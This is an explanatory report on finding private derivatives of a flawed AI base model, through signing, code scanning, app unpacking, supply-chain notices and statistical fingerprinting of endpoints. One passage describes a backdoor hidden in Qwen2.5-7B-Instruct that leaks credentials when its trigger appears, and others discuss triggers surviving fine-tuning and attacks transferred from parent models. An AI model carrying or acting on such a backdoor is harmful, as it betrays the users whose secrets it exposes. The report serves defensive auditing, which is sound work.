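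Unlike the generator, a private organisation can write the record during training, while the starting weights are loaded and nobody has to guess what they are. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that records the datasets, software environment and file hashes as the model trains, then signs the result. If the agency had used a similar tool, the hashes would have identified the files in `/models/base-b`, and the folder's name would not have mattered.

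### Microsoft and Nvidia on provenance and signing

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they advise organisations to use a cryptographic signature to confirm that a model file is the one the developer published before testing what the model does. If a model has no signature, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

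The companies chose this order because testing shows how a model behaves but can't establish what it is. The article cites the security company ProjectDiscovery, which used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and its trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. Ordinary tests would probably not include the trigger, but a signature check would show that the file wasn't Alibaba's.

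Signatures are less useful if the model was already flawed when the developer published it. Heron's files would pass the check even though they contain the trigger. The agency could still use the signature to confirm which release it had, and so whether the notice applied. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. To preserve the link to Heron, the agency would need to sign letter-writer itself and record Heron's signature beside its own.

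The guidance also recommends watching for newly reported vulnerabilities and new variants of a model, which is only practical if an organisation knows which models it has. Microsoft sells access to models, and Nvidia is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Both companies therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice on signing still seems sound. The magazine describes the tools that Nvidia released with Microsoft and other partners that December as tools for evaluating models and reducing their risks, so organisations will have to look elsewhere for help with tracing a model's parents.

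### Why organisations keep fine-tunes private

The law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights* that open-weight models appeal to organisations with sensitive commercial information or regulated data because they can run entirely on systems the organisation controls. A fine-tune made from such data is sensitive too. It may contain years of a company's expertise, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so publishing letter-writer could expose taxpayers' letters. An organisation may also want to hide the name of the base model, because an attacker who knows it can look up that model's flaws.

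According to Cooley, open-weight licences can limit commercial use or forbid using the model to develop a competing one. A company that suspects it has broken such a term won't want the developer to learn about its fine-tune, however serious the flaw.

Cooley points out that an organisation running a model privately also becomes responsible for managing its vulnerabilities. The firm advises checking the origin of any weights that were modified or came through an intermediary. If a contractor is supplying the finished model, the best time to ask which base model it uses is before signing the contract, because the contractor still wants the work.

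None of these reasons prevents an organisation from acting on a notice. If the developer publishes the hashes, names and test inputs, the organisation can match them against its inventory without telling anyone that it uses the model. But the developer then can't tell whether an organisation checked and found nothing or never read the warning. A regulator or industry body could provide some of this information by asking its members how many derivatives they found and repaired, and passing on only the totals. Suppliers can also confirm in writing whether a notice applies to their product, without naming the base of every model they sell.

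An organisation that has to send a private fine-tune to a contractor can use encryption to keep a record of where the model runs. OPAQUE's proposed standard, Weight Custody Manifest, keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the model builder's conditions. A service called a key broker then releases the decryption key, and the builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change. If the broker logged its decisions, the tax agency could see which of a contractor's machines had unlocked letter-writer and, after a flaw notice, refuse further requests for the key.

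The standard is still a preview for developers. Help Net Security reports that its public test suite uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of graphics processors, and that the system can't detect an attacker who has extracted a valid key from the hardware. The standard also doesn't cover the original Heron, which the contractor could still download from a hub and tune again.

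## Models built into software products and devices

The tax agency could search its own disks and logs because it ran its models itself. The buyer of a finished product usually can't do that. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer can only go by what the vendor says and what the product sends over the network. If it runs on the buyer's phone, computer or appliance, the buyer at least has a copy of the model file.

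### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a code editor in which AI models write and change software on request. On 19 March 2026 its maker, Anysphere, launched a coding model named Composer 2. The launch post gave prices and test scores and mentioned continued training, but did not name the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The base was Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A flaw in Kimi K2.5 could have affected many people, since Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to Bloomberg figures in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

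VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn worked out the base within hours. Fynn ran a proxy on a local machine, sent Cursor's traffic through it and read the requests that the editor was making. One of them contained the model's identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

"k2p5" is K2.5 with the point written as "p", and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. "0317" is probably 17 March, two days before the launch.

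Cursor's Lee Robinson soon confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, and co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving this out of the launch post "a miss". Moonshot then said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI. Moonshot was "proud" that its model had provided the foundation, according to the post quoted in Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*.

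The derivative was on record before the public heard of it, because Cursor had trained it and Fireworks had held its weights during training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that after every step of reinforcement learning, Cursor uploaded the changes to shared storage. Clusters of machines in the United States and Europe then downloaded the changes and rebuilt the model, and Fireworks ran it there so that it could attempt practice tasks.

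Moonshot's statement confirms that there was a commercial arrangement, but not when the company learned that Composer 2 was the result. The Decoder credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model, not to Fynn. If that's right, some of the base model's developers had to investigate a derivative that their company's commercial arrangements already covered.

Customers had no such records, and a hub wouldn't have helped them. When Composer 2 launched, VentureBeat found no sign that it was available outside Cursor, so there was no public model page on which to name its parent model. An investigator who had found a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have done better to ask Moonshot and Fireworks to forward a warning to the companies that used the model commercially.

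Kimi K2's licence should have provided another clue, because it requires products above a revenue threshold to display the model's name. Cursor was far above that threshold, with annual revenue that Financial Express puts at more than $2 billion. VentureBeat questions whether Cursor had met the attribution terms for K2.5, though the agreement through Fireworks may have changed those terms. The launch did not mention the name, so a search for products displaying "Kimi" would have missed Cursor.

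### What the Cursor case adds to a search

Fynn's method works only as long as the product's traffic includes a name that identifies the underlying model. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, the previous model, and quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Anyone who repeated the test a week later could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the report was false. An investigator who finds an identifier should save the whole request, with the date and the product's version.

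A vendor can also give the model a neutral name, as Fynn suggested Cursor should have done, or choose the model on its own servers, where the customer's proxy can't record the choice. The investigator then has to ask the vendor or use statistical tests to compare the product's answers with those of known models.

It isn't clear how much of the base model's behaviour survived in Composer 2. Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. According to Cursor's technical report, the company first trained the base further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning to update all the weights. On Cursor's own coding test, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi on the same test,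 but Cursor measured only 65.1 for Kimi using Cursor's own software.

These numbers don't show whether a particular flaw survived. Training on code might have removed a tendency to write insecure programs, if the training penalised it. A hidden trigger that never came up in the practice tasks could have survived, because the training would not have penalised it. Cursor would have to test the model to find out.

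If the test found the flaw, Cursor could replace the model on the servers that run it, but it couldn't recall the model-written code that customers had already put into their own products. A coding vendor therefore needs to warn customers even after replacing a flawed model, and to tell them the dates when it was in use.

Cursor has since disclosed, in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, that the base is Kimi K2.5. On its page for Composer 2.5, Cursor states that this newer model comes from the same checkpoint, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained it in much the same way. A flaw in Kimi K2.5 would therefore be a reason to check both models. In June 2026 the company said that it was training its next model from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. That model wouldn't be a derivative of Kimi, so it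 matters which model a customer was using and when.

The technical report also mentions derivatives that never became a product. To test whether more training on code would help later, Cursor trained Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B with three amounts of computing power, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to each version. If Cursor kept the files, they are private derivatives of a Qwen model. Someone tracing a flaw in that Qwen model who asked only what Composer is built on would get a truthful answer but miss these derivatives.

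Windsurf, another code editor, said that its new model had a "leading open-source base model" but didn't name it, as Willison observed in *Introducing SWE-1.5*. Cursor hadn't named the base of its first Composer model either.

A customer can still ask such a vendor whether a flaw notice applies to its product, and the question should cover any models the product used in the past year.

### Tracing a product through its code

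When a product's code is public, an outsider can read which model it loads without asking the vendor. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. "LLMware" is their word for software that contains or calls a large language model.

They looked for GitHub projects that use any of 23 Python libraries maintained by Hugging Face. Code that uses these libraries often gives the model's name in plain text, as in this line:

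`AutoModel.from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`

Because an ordinary text search would also find such names in comments and abandoned code, the researchers used a program that analyses the code's structure. It keeps only actual calls to the libraries and works out what name each call passes. The researchers then checked whether the name belonged to a language model on Hugging Face, and used the hub's metadata to trace the model's ancestors.

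The February 2025 search found 28,065 projects that used the libraries. The researchers could link 12,180 of them (43%) to 3,988 models on the hub. They checked 50 of the links by hand, and all were correct.

Many of the other 15,885 projects may be more useful for finding off-hub derivatives. The researchers dropped model names that were invalid or no longer led to a model on the hub. Some of these names could refer to models that the owner has since deleted or made private, and others to folders on the developer's own disk, such as `./our-model`. An investigator should list these names as unresolved and ask each project's owner about them.

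The sample is also narrow, covering only public Python projects with at least five GitHub stars. The last part of the trace has the same gaps as the hub's metadata.

A software company can run the same search on its own closed code, with better results. Where the code takes the model's name from a settings file, an outsider may be unable to identify the model, but the company can open the file or run the program and record what it loads. It should check every version that customers still use, since older versions may load a different model.

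The study gives some idea of how project owners respond to reports from outsiders. The researchers reported 60 licence conflicts to owners, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of writing. In a separate sample of licence discussions, 61% of those on GitHub were closed within a day, while half of those on Hugging Face model pages were still open. Owners might respond faster to a dangerous flaw than to a licensing problem, but they would have to retrain a fine-tune, whereas changing a licence takes minutes. If a flawed model has both a hub page and a GitHub project, it makes sense to post the warning on both.

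### Who controls a model on a device

Models that run on the user's own device fall into groups according to who can list them and who can replace them.

| Where the model is | Who can list it | Who can replace it | Copies likely to stay flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed by the operating system | The company behind the operating system | The same company, through a system update | Devices that are switched off or no longer get updates |
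| Packed inside an app | The app's developer, or anyone who can unpack the app | The developer, through a new release | Apps that users don't update or developers have abandoned |
| Fixed in a device's firmware (its built-in software) | The device maker, if its suppliers have told it | The device maker or a supplier, if the device accepts updates | Devices that are offline or out of support |

Some models are supplied through the operating system, including Google's Gemini Nano, Apple's on-device language model and Microsoft's Phi Silica. On Android, a system service called AICore downloads and updates Gemini Nano. Microsoft delivers Phi Silica to certain Windows PCs through Windows Update, and Apple updates its model along with its operating systems. Apps send requests to the shared model and don't contain a copy of it, so unpacking an app won't reveal the model's weights.

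The unchanged model is almost as easy to track and repair this way as it would be in a closed service. The company has a short list of the versions it has released, and it can send a repaired one to every device that still takes updates, even if it doesn't know which apps use the model. To warn the developers of those apps, it could search the apps in its store for calls to the model.

Adapters complicate the repair. When Apple opened its model to other companies' apps in 2025, it let developers train their own adapters but tied each one to a single version of the model. Suppose a travel company has made an adapter for version 1, and Apple then finds a flaw and fixes it in version 2. The old adapter doesn't work with version 2, so the company has to train another. On phones that still have version 1, the app keeps using the flawed model. Withdrawing the adapter wouldn't help those users,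 because the flaw is in Apple's model. The company would have to switch the feature off on those phones until they update.

Developers need Apple's permission to release an app with an adapter, so Apple can use its permission list to find the companies to warn, much like the access list for a gated model. Developers don't need permission to train or test an adapter, so here too the list leaves out any that were never released.

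A skilled device owner may also be able to extract the weights. The operating-system company would then be in the same position as Mistral after its leak.

### How researchers unpack an app

When an app contains its own model, the developer should be able to list it, but outsiders can often check for themselves. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, did this for Android apps, and Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, refined the method. It works like this:

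1. Take the app's installation file apart with a program such as Apktool, which recovers its contents in nearly their original form.
2. Look for files named like models. Both studies looked for TensorFlow Lite, a Google format for running models on phones.
3. Load each model and give it random data, to check that the file is complete and works.
4. Write the model out as a list of layers, with each layer's name, shape and type of number, and compare the list with those of public models.
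5. If the structure is at least 80% similar to that of a public model, compare the numbers inside the layers.

The structural score in the 2021 study is twice the number of matching layers, divided by the total number of layers in the two models. Matching layers must appear in the same order in both models, but other layers may come between them. If an app's model has 32 layers, a public model has 30 and 28 of them match, the score is 56 divided by 62, or about 90%. Huang and Chen later counted how many layers would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one model's sequence of layers into the other's. This method works well when developers have added layers to a public model.

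Unrelated models can share a structure, so identical numbers are much stronger evidence than a high structural score. Huang and Chen measure the longest unbroken run of layers whose numbers are identical in both models. They give the example of MobileNetV2, a public image model with 156 layers. If a developer freezes 154 of them and trains only the new layers at the end, the resulting model is 98.72% identical to its parent by this measure.

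### What the Android study found

Huang and colleagues collected 62,822 apps from Google Play categories where apps often work with images. They found 267 working TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of the apps. Of those models, 182 were identical and came with Google's Mobile Vision framework, a package of ready-made image functions. They compared the remaining 85 with the 91 models then on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection.

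In the paper's results, 43 of the 85 models (50.59%) were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model. The introduction and conclusion give 61.18%, which would be 52 models. That is also how many of the 85 closely resembled a model in another app, so the higher figure may come from using the wrong count. The lower figure is safer because a breakdown by task type supports it.

Some of the 43 models may not derive from the public models they resemble. Only six shared more than 95% of their parameter values with the public model, although a real fine-tune can share far fewer if its developer retrained more of the layers. Twenty-one resembled MobileNet. All 43 were image models, and the researchers found no close public match for any text or speech model.

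The study also tested whether an app's model inherits its parent's weaknesses, which warnings about derivatives usually have to assume. The researchers chose ten apps whose models came from MobileNet, found ten images for each and altered them in ways people wouldn't notice. Across 11 attack methods, the apps' models misclassified an average of 23% of the images when the researchers designed the alterations using the public parent, compared with 7% when they used a randomly chosen public model.

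The apps whose models most resembled their parent were the easiest to fool. A model for recognising skin cancers shared 98.46% of its parameters with MobileNet, and attacks based on MobileNet fooled it 57% of the time. The test covered only ten apps with ten images each, and it used altered photographs, which are a different problem from hidden triggers. Still, the result supports checking the least-changed derivatives first. In the later study, Huang and Chen attacked 53 apps that contained fine-tuned models and succeeded against 38 (71.7%).

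These historical figures shouldn't be used to estimate how many apps contain a given language model today. In the 2021 sample, 255 of the 267 models were of a type mainly used for images, and the search covered one file format on one operating system. A survey of language models would have to detect the formats developers now use to package them and search beyond the installation file.

### Encryption, conversion and later downloads

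The comparison does not work on a model that the developer has encrypted inside an app. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 120 popular apps that use deep learning, in which 47 (39.2%) took steps to protect their models. The app still has to decrypt the model to run it, so a specialist may be able to copy it from the phone's memory. Huang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers extracted private models from apps. Extracting a model takes much more effort for each app, and the app's terms may forbid it.

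Converting a model to a phone format unintentionally hides it because, like compression, conversion changes the file's hash. It often rounds the model's weights too, so even an unmodified copy can fail a test that requires exact equality. An investigator should convert the public model in the same way before comparing the two. Turning a phone model back into a trainable one is harder. TensorFlow's official tool for this has been obsolete since version 1.9, as Huang and Chen point out.

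Some apps download their model only after installation. The Android studies unpacked installation files, so they would have missed these models. Language models are especially likely to be downloaded later because they are large. A model with 3 billion weights takes up about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which is a lot to add to every installation when some users will never open the AI feature.

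To find a model like this, the investigator has to install the app on a test phone, use every feature that might need a model, and then look through the app's storage for large new files. Repeating the test on a cheaper phone and with another language setting is worthwhile, because the developer may supply different models for different phones and languages. The download address can also help identify the model if it leads to a hub or contains the model's name.

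Repairs are easier when an app downloads its model after installation. If the app checks for new models, the developer can put a new one on its server without waiting for users to update the app. But two phones with the same version of the app may then have different models, so a warning that gives only the app's version can mislead people. It should also include the version or hash of the model file.

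### Suppliers who don't pass on the name

The 182 identical models in the Android study show how a developer can ship a model without choosing one. Developers who added Google's Mobile Vision framework got the models with it. They may have thought of the framework only as a tool for finding faces or reading barcodes, and some probably didn't know their apps contained AI models.

The supply chain is usually longer for devices. Suppose a company sells cameras that count the people entering a shop. It buys the camera module from an electronics supplier. The supplier licenses the counting software from a third firm, which made it by fine-tuning a public image model. Then somebody finds that the public model fails to detect people in wheelchairs. The shop knows the camera's brand and the camera maker knows who supplied the module, but only the software firm knows which public model it used.

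The camera maker can test the camera before any supplier replies by showing it the images that exposed the flaw in the base model. If the camera miscounts, the maker has a problem to fix, whether or not the camera's model derives from that base. A correct count does not rule out the flaw, because the lens, the lighting or other software might have changed the result.

Meanwhile it should check purchase records to find out which supplier's module went into which production run. Manufacturers often change suppliers without changing the product's name, so two cameras with the same label may contain different models. The serial numbers then show which cameras to check, and sales and warranty records show where some of them went.

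The camera maker can use a supplier list to find out whom to ask, but the list seldom shows what is in the product. The module might be listed as "vision software, version 4", which doesn't suggest a public image model. The contract may be more useful, as it may require the supplier to report defects, identify its own suppliers or provide updates for a number of years. If the contract forbids the camera maker from unpacking the software, the maker should ask for permission first. Product-security law may give the maker further rights to information.

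If the contract covers none of this, the camera maker can still send the flaw notice up the supply chain. Each company should either answer for its own part or forward the notice to its supplier, then report back. The camera maker can act on a reply such as "affected, fixed in version 4.2". If the reply is "unknown", the camera maker should set a date after which it will test the module itself or stop shipping it.

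To fix the flaw, the software firm has to retrain its model, the module supplier has to build the new model into its firmware, and the camera maker has to test the update and offer it to shops. If one of these companies has closed or no longer supports the product, the others may know which model is flawed but have no way to replace it. The camera maker could then switch off the counting feature remotely, if the camera is online, or offer the shop a different camera.

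As with a contractor's model, the camera maker should ask about the base model before signing with the supplier, and should ask for its details with each firmware release. If the supplier considers those details secret, a neutral third party can hold them and release them when someone reports a flaw or the supplier goes out of business.

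## Identifying the model behind an unnamed or misnamed endpoint or file

Sometimes nobody in the supply chain knows which model a product contains, or the people who know won't reply. An investigator can then compare the model's answers or weights with those of a known model. This comparison gives statistical evidence, whereas a host's training record, or an identifier like the one that leaked from Cursor, gives the model's name. Comparison is therefore best kept for cases where no such record or identifier exists, or where there is reason to doubt it.

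### Two questions and three kinds of access

When a relay sells access to a model it calls GPT-5, a customer may want to know whether GPT-5 really produces the answers, which is a question of identity. The question is one of ancestry when an investigator wants to know whether the model behind a firm's "support-bot" endpoint descends from a flawed version of Llama.

An identity test checks whether an endpoint serves exactly the named model, while an ancestry test checks whether its model was derived from that one. The two tests need almost opposite properties. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a fingerprint should stay the same when someone fine-tunes the model, while an audit of a named model should detect any change. A fine-tune of Llama sold as plain Llama should therefore fail an identity test and pass an ancestry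 test. An endpoint that fails an identity test against a flawed model may still serve a derivative of it.

The choice of test also depends on whether the endpoint returns token probabilities or only the finished text. Token probabilities are the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens (pieces of text) before it picks one.

| What the investigator has | To check a model's identity | To check its ancestry |
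|---|---|---|
| The weights | Compare the file's hash with the developer's | Compare the structure and values of the weights |
| Token probabilities | Compare them with a trusted copy's | Compare patterns in them with the base model's, or look for traces of the base's training |
| Text only | Compare many answers with a trusted copy's | Check whether the answers agree with the base's more than with unrelated models' |

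Hosts differ in whether they return token probabilities, and for how many tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, Together AI returned them for one, and Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic returned none. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar endpoint should first check whether it returns probabilities, because tests that need only text are generally weaker.

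### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test is the simplest way to check a model's identity from its text output. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. The auditor can run the trusted copy if the claimed model is open-weight, but has to use the developer's own endpoint as the reference if it is closed.

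Cai and colleagues used a version called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and they counted the positions at which both answers have the same token. The statistic is then:

`MMD² = (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)`

Suppose two endpoint answers match at 12 positions on average, two reference answers also match at 12, and one of each matches at only 7. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 14 = 10. If the mixed pairs had matched at 12 positions too, it would have been zero. (These figures are invented.)

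To find out whether 10 is large, the auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the statistic again. Suppose eight of 1,000 such shuffles give a result of 10 or more. The p-value is then 8 in 1,000, or 0.008. Auditors usually reject the claim that the models are the same if the p-value is below 0.05, so about 5% of endpoints that do serve the claimed model will fail the test.

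This test is poor at detecting compression. When Cai and colleagues replaced smaller models with 8-bit copies, the test usually caught the change in about 5% of trials, and always in fewer than 20%. A 5% detection rate is about what chance would produce if the test wrongly rejects 5% of honest endpoints. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models, but these told the original from the compressed copy with only about 50% accuracy. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

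This weakness is serious for a customer who has paid for the uncompressed model, but it matters less to someone tracing a flaw, who is looking for compressed copies too.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, and it works with ordinary questions. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the claimed model, so the test suits open-weight models. In their experiments it worked like this:

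1. Choose 100 prompts. The researchers took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Send each prompt to the endpoint once, and run it 100 times on the trusted copy with the same settings.
3. Score every answer. For each token in it, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor notes the position of the one that appeared. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high.
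4. For each prompt, work out where the endpoint's score falls among the trusted copy's 100 scores.
5. Test whether the resulting 100 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The value in step 4 is:

`r = (number of lower reference scores + U × number of equal ones) / m`

Here m is the number of reference answers, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If 73 of the 100 reference scores are lower, 4 are equal and U is 0.5, then r is 0.75.

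If the endpoint serves the claimed model, its answer is just another draw from the same source and is as likely to land near the bottom of the 100 as near the top. With a different model, the values tend to bunch together. Step 5 measures this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

`ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) ]²`

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest value. If the values were evenly spaced, r(i) would equal (2i − 1)/(2n), so the statistic grows as the values move away from even spacing.

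With four prompts, the evenly spaced positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the endpoint's values are 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, ω² is about 0.02. If they are 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, it is about 0.78, because every answer is unusually improbable under the trusted copy. The auditor compares the statistic with the values that a genuine copy would produce by chance, and rejects the claim if the p-value is below 0.05.

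Zhu and colleagues ran the test while varying the share of answers that came from a substitute, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over all shares. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three small models and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit copies, so this test misses mild compression too.

It did better with fine-tunes, detecting a change within the first pass through a training set of 500 examples. If a host serves its own unlisted fine-tune under the base model's name, an identity test therefore has a good chance of exposing it.

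### Why an honest endpoint can fail

Two endpoints that serve the same model can give different answers, because their hosts may choose different temperatures, penalise repeated words, compress the weights or add hidden instructions before the user's question. Hosts often don't document these choices. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup may therefore mistake a difference in settings for a different model.

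A missing space can distort a test's results. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test reported a difference in every trial, while their own test did so in 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text and disrupted MMD's position-by-position comparison. After the researchers restored the space, MMD reported a difference in 21% of trials.

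*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for differences in an honest host's settings. The test measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, subtracts the value expected for a typical answer and divides by the standard deviation. It then finds the single temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. An honest host's settings should shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model should produce individual answers that remain unlikely at any temperature.

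The auditor sets the threshold for this count by running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so the auditor would flag an endpoint that gave eight odd answers.

The researchers collected 143,955 responses through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. They set a false-alarm limit of 10% of audits for each ordinary honest endpoint. There were 26 such endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. All met the limit, and the worst failed 6.9% of audits.

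They also simulated hosts that answered 10% of requests with a substitute model. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and type of request. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and used a few minutes of graphics processor time.

The hardest substitute to catch was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When the developer's own platform served it and the answers were long, the test never caught more than 7% of substitutions, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. An investigator could therefore miss a flawed older release that a host still serves under the newer name.

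The test's allowance for legitimate settings also has limits. One host openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A Gemma endpoint whose only known peculiarity was 4-bit compression failed 13.5% of audits with long answers. The developer's own Qwen endpoint would have failed 26.9% of audits with short answers if the researchers had left repetition penalties out of the configurations they counted as legitimate.

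Allowing for more honest variation can also make a test less sensitive. When Mei and colleagues calibrated adapted versions of the rank-based test and MMD on the same configurations, neither detected any of the main 10% substitutions. An auditor should therefore ask the host for its temperature, penalties, compression and added instructions, then reproduce them in the reference copy so that the test has less honest variation to allow for.

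### Relays and false names

Relays are the most likely place to find a model under a false name, because their customers can't see where requests go. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 relays that 187 academic papers had used to reach models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They tested three of the relays in depth, with eight models at each, or 24 endpoints in total.

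Their main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official endpoint.

In four of those 11 failures, the closest match was another developer's model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one sold as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B. In the other seven, the closest match was a different model from the same developer, and not always a cheaper one. For example, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini resembled the full GPT-5. Some of these could be honest mix-ups between versions or fingerprinting errors.

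To test LLMmap's fingerprinting, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest and three dishonest endpoints of their own. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be expected to fail by mistake, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures. But the test covered only three claimed models under controlled conditions, and the researchers say that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it.

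Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why. The fingerprint matched the advertised model at all three relays, yet accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from 83.82% at Google's endpoint to about 37% at the relays. Either the fingerprint was wrong, or something other than the choice of model had changed the answers.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more relays in a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, but didn't try to identify the models behind them. The 20 relays sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually got right and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong, then asked each question five times.

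Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The sample wasn't random, and the gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so a low price is only a reason to look more closely.

The researchers retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. They didn't retest the official endpoints in the same way, so they can't tell how many of those changes came from the relays and how many from noise. An audit should therefore state when it was done, and an endpoint that passed last month may need another test.

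Customers of a relay that sold GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 would also ignore a warning about a flaw in GLM-4-9B. The relay's records should show where it sent their requests, but Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 relays belonged to anonymous individuals. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

### Fingerprints of ancestry

An investigator with an unnamed file can start with the layer-by-layer comparison from the Android studies. That comparison can miss a derivative if fine-tuning has changed every layer, so more tolerant methods compare mathematical summaries of the weights. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues, which describe a whole table of weights. In its tests on Llama 2 7B, the fingerprint stayed close to the original model's even after fine-tuning had badly damaged performance.

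If the weights aren't available but token probabilities are, the investigator can compare how the models respond to the same inputs. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a study published by Cisco and VAIL, a company that makes model fingerprints, tried both approaches. It examined Nvidia's Nemotron models because Nvidia documents what it built them from. Some descend from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama, and others from Nvidia's own weights.

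Cisco's software combined five measurements of the weights into one similarity score and compared 184 models. VAIL's software ran fixed inputs through 1,159 models and built a fingerprint of each from its raw scores for possible next tokens. VAIL's method needs more access than a text-only endpoint provides.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed its nearest neighbours in the catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. They then divided the average share of Qwen neighbours by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue. A result of 1 would mean Qwen models appeared no more often than by chance.

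| | Cisco (weights) | VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the catalogue | 184 | 1,159 |
| Nemotron models with known Qwen ancestry | 22 | 27 |
| Neighbours counted for each model | 15 | 100 |
| Qwen's share of those neighbours | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Ratio | 1.74 | 1.89 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.46–2.02 | 1.53–2.24 |

Nemotron models built from Llama had far fewer Qwen neighbours, 0% in Cisco's catalogue and 3.9% in VAIL's. Two different methods can therefore detect traces of a model's ancestry after Nvidia has trained it further and released it under Nvidia's own name.

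But these are averages for a group, and an investigator usually has to decide about one model. In Cisco's results, each Nemotron model with Qwen ancestry had one to five Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, and the range was the same for the models built from Nvidia's own weights. So someone who found three Qwen neighbours around an unnamed model couldn't tell which group it belonged to. In VAIL's results, at least one model with documented Qwen ancestry had no Qwen neighbours.

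Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain why VAIL found a raised share of Qwen neighbours (20.4%) even around models built from Nvidia's own weights. Shared tokenizers, designs and training goals can have similar effects. Chang and colleagues took each model's ancestry from Nvidia's documentation and checked whether the fingerprints agreed, rather than using the fingerprints to discover it.

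### Testing one suspected parent

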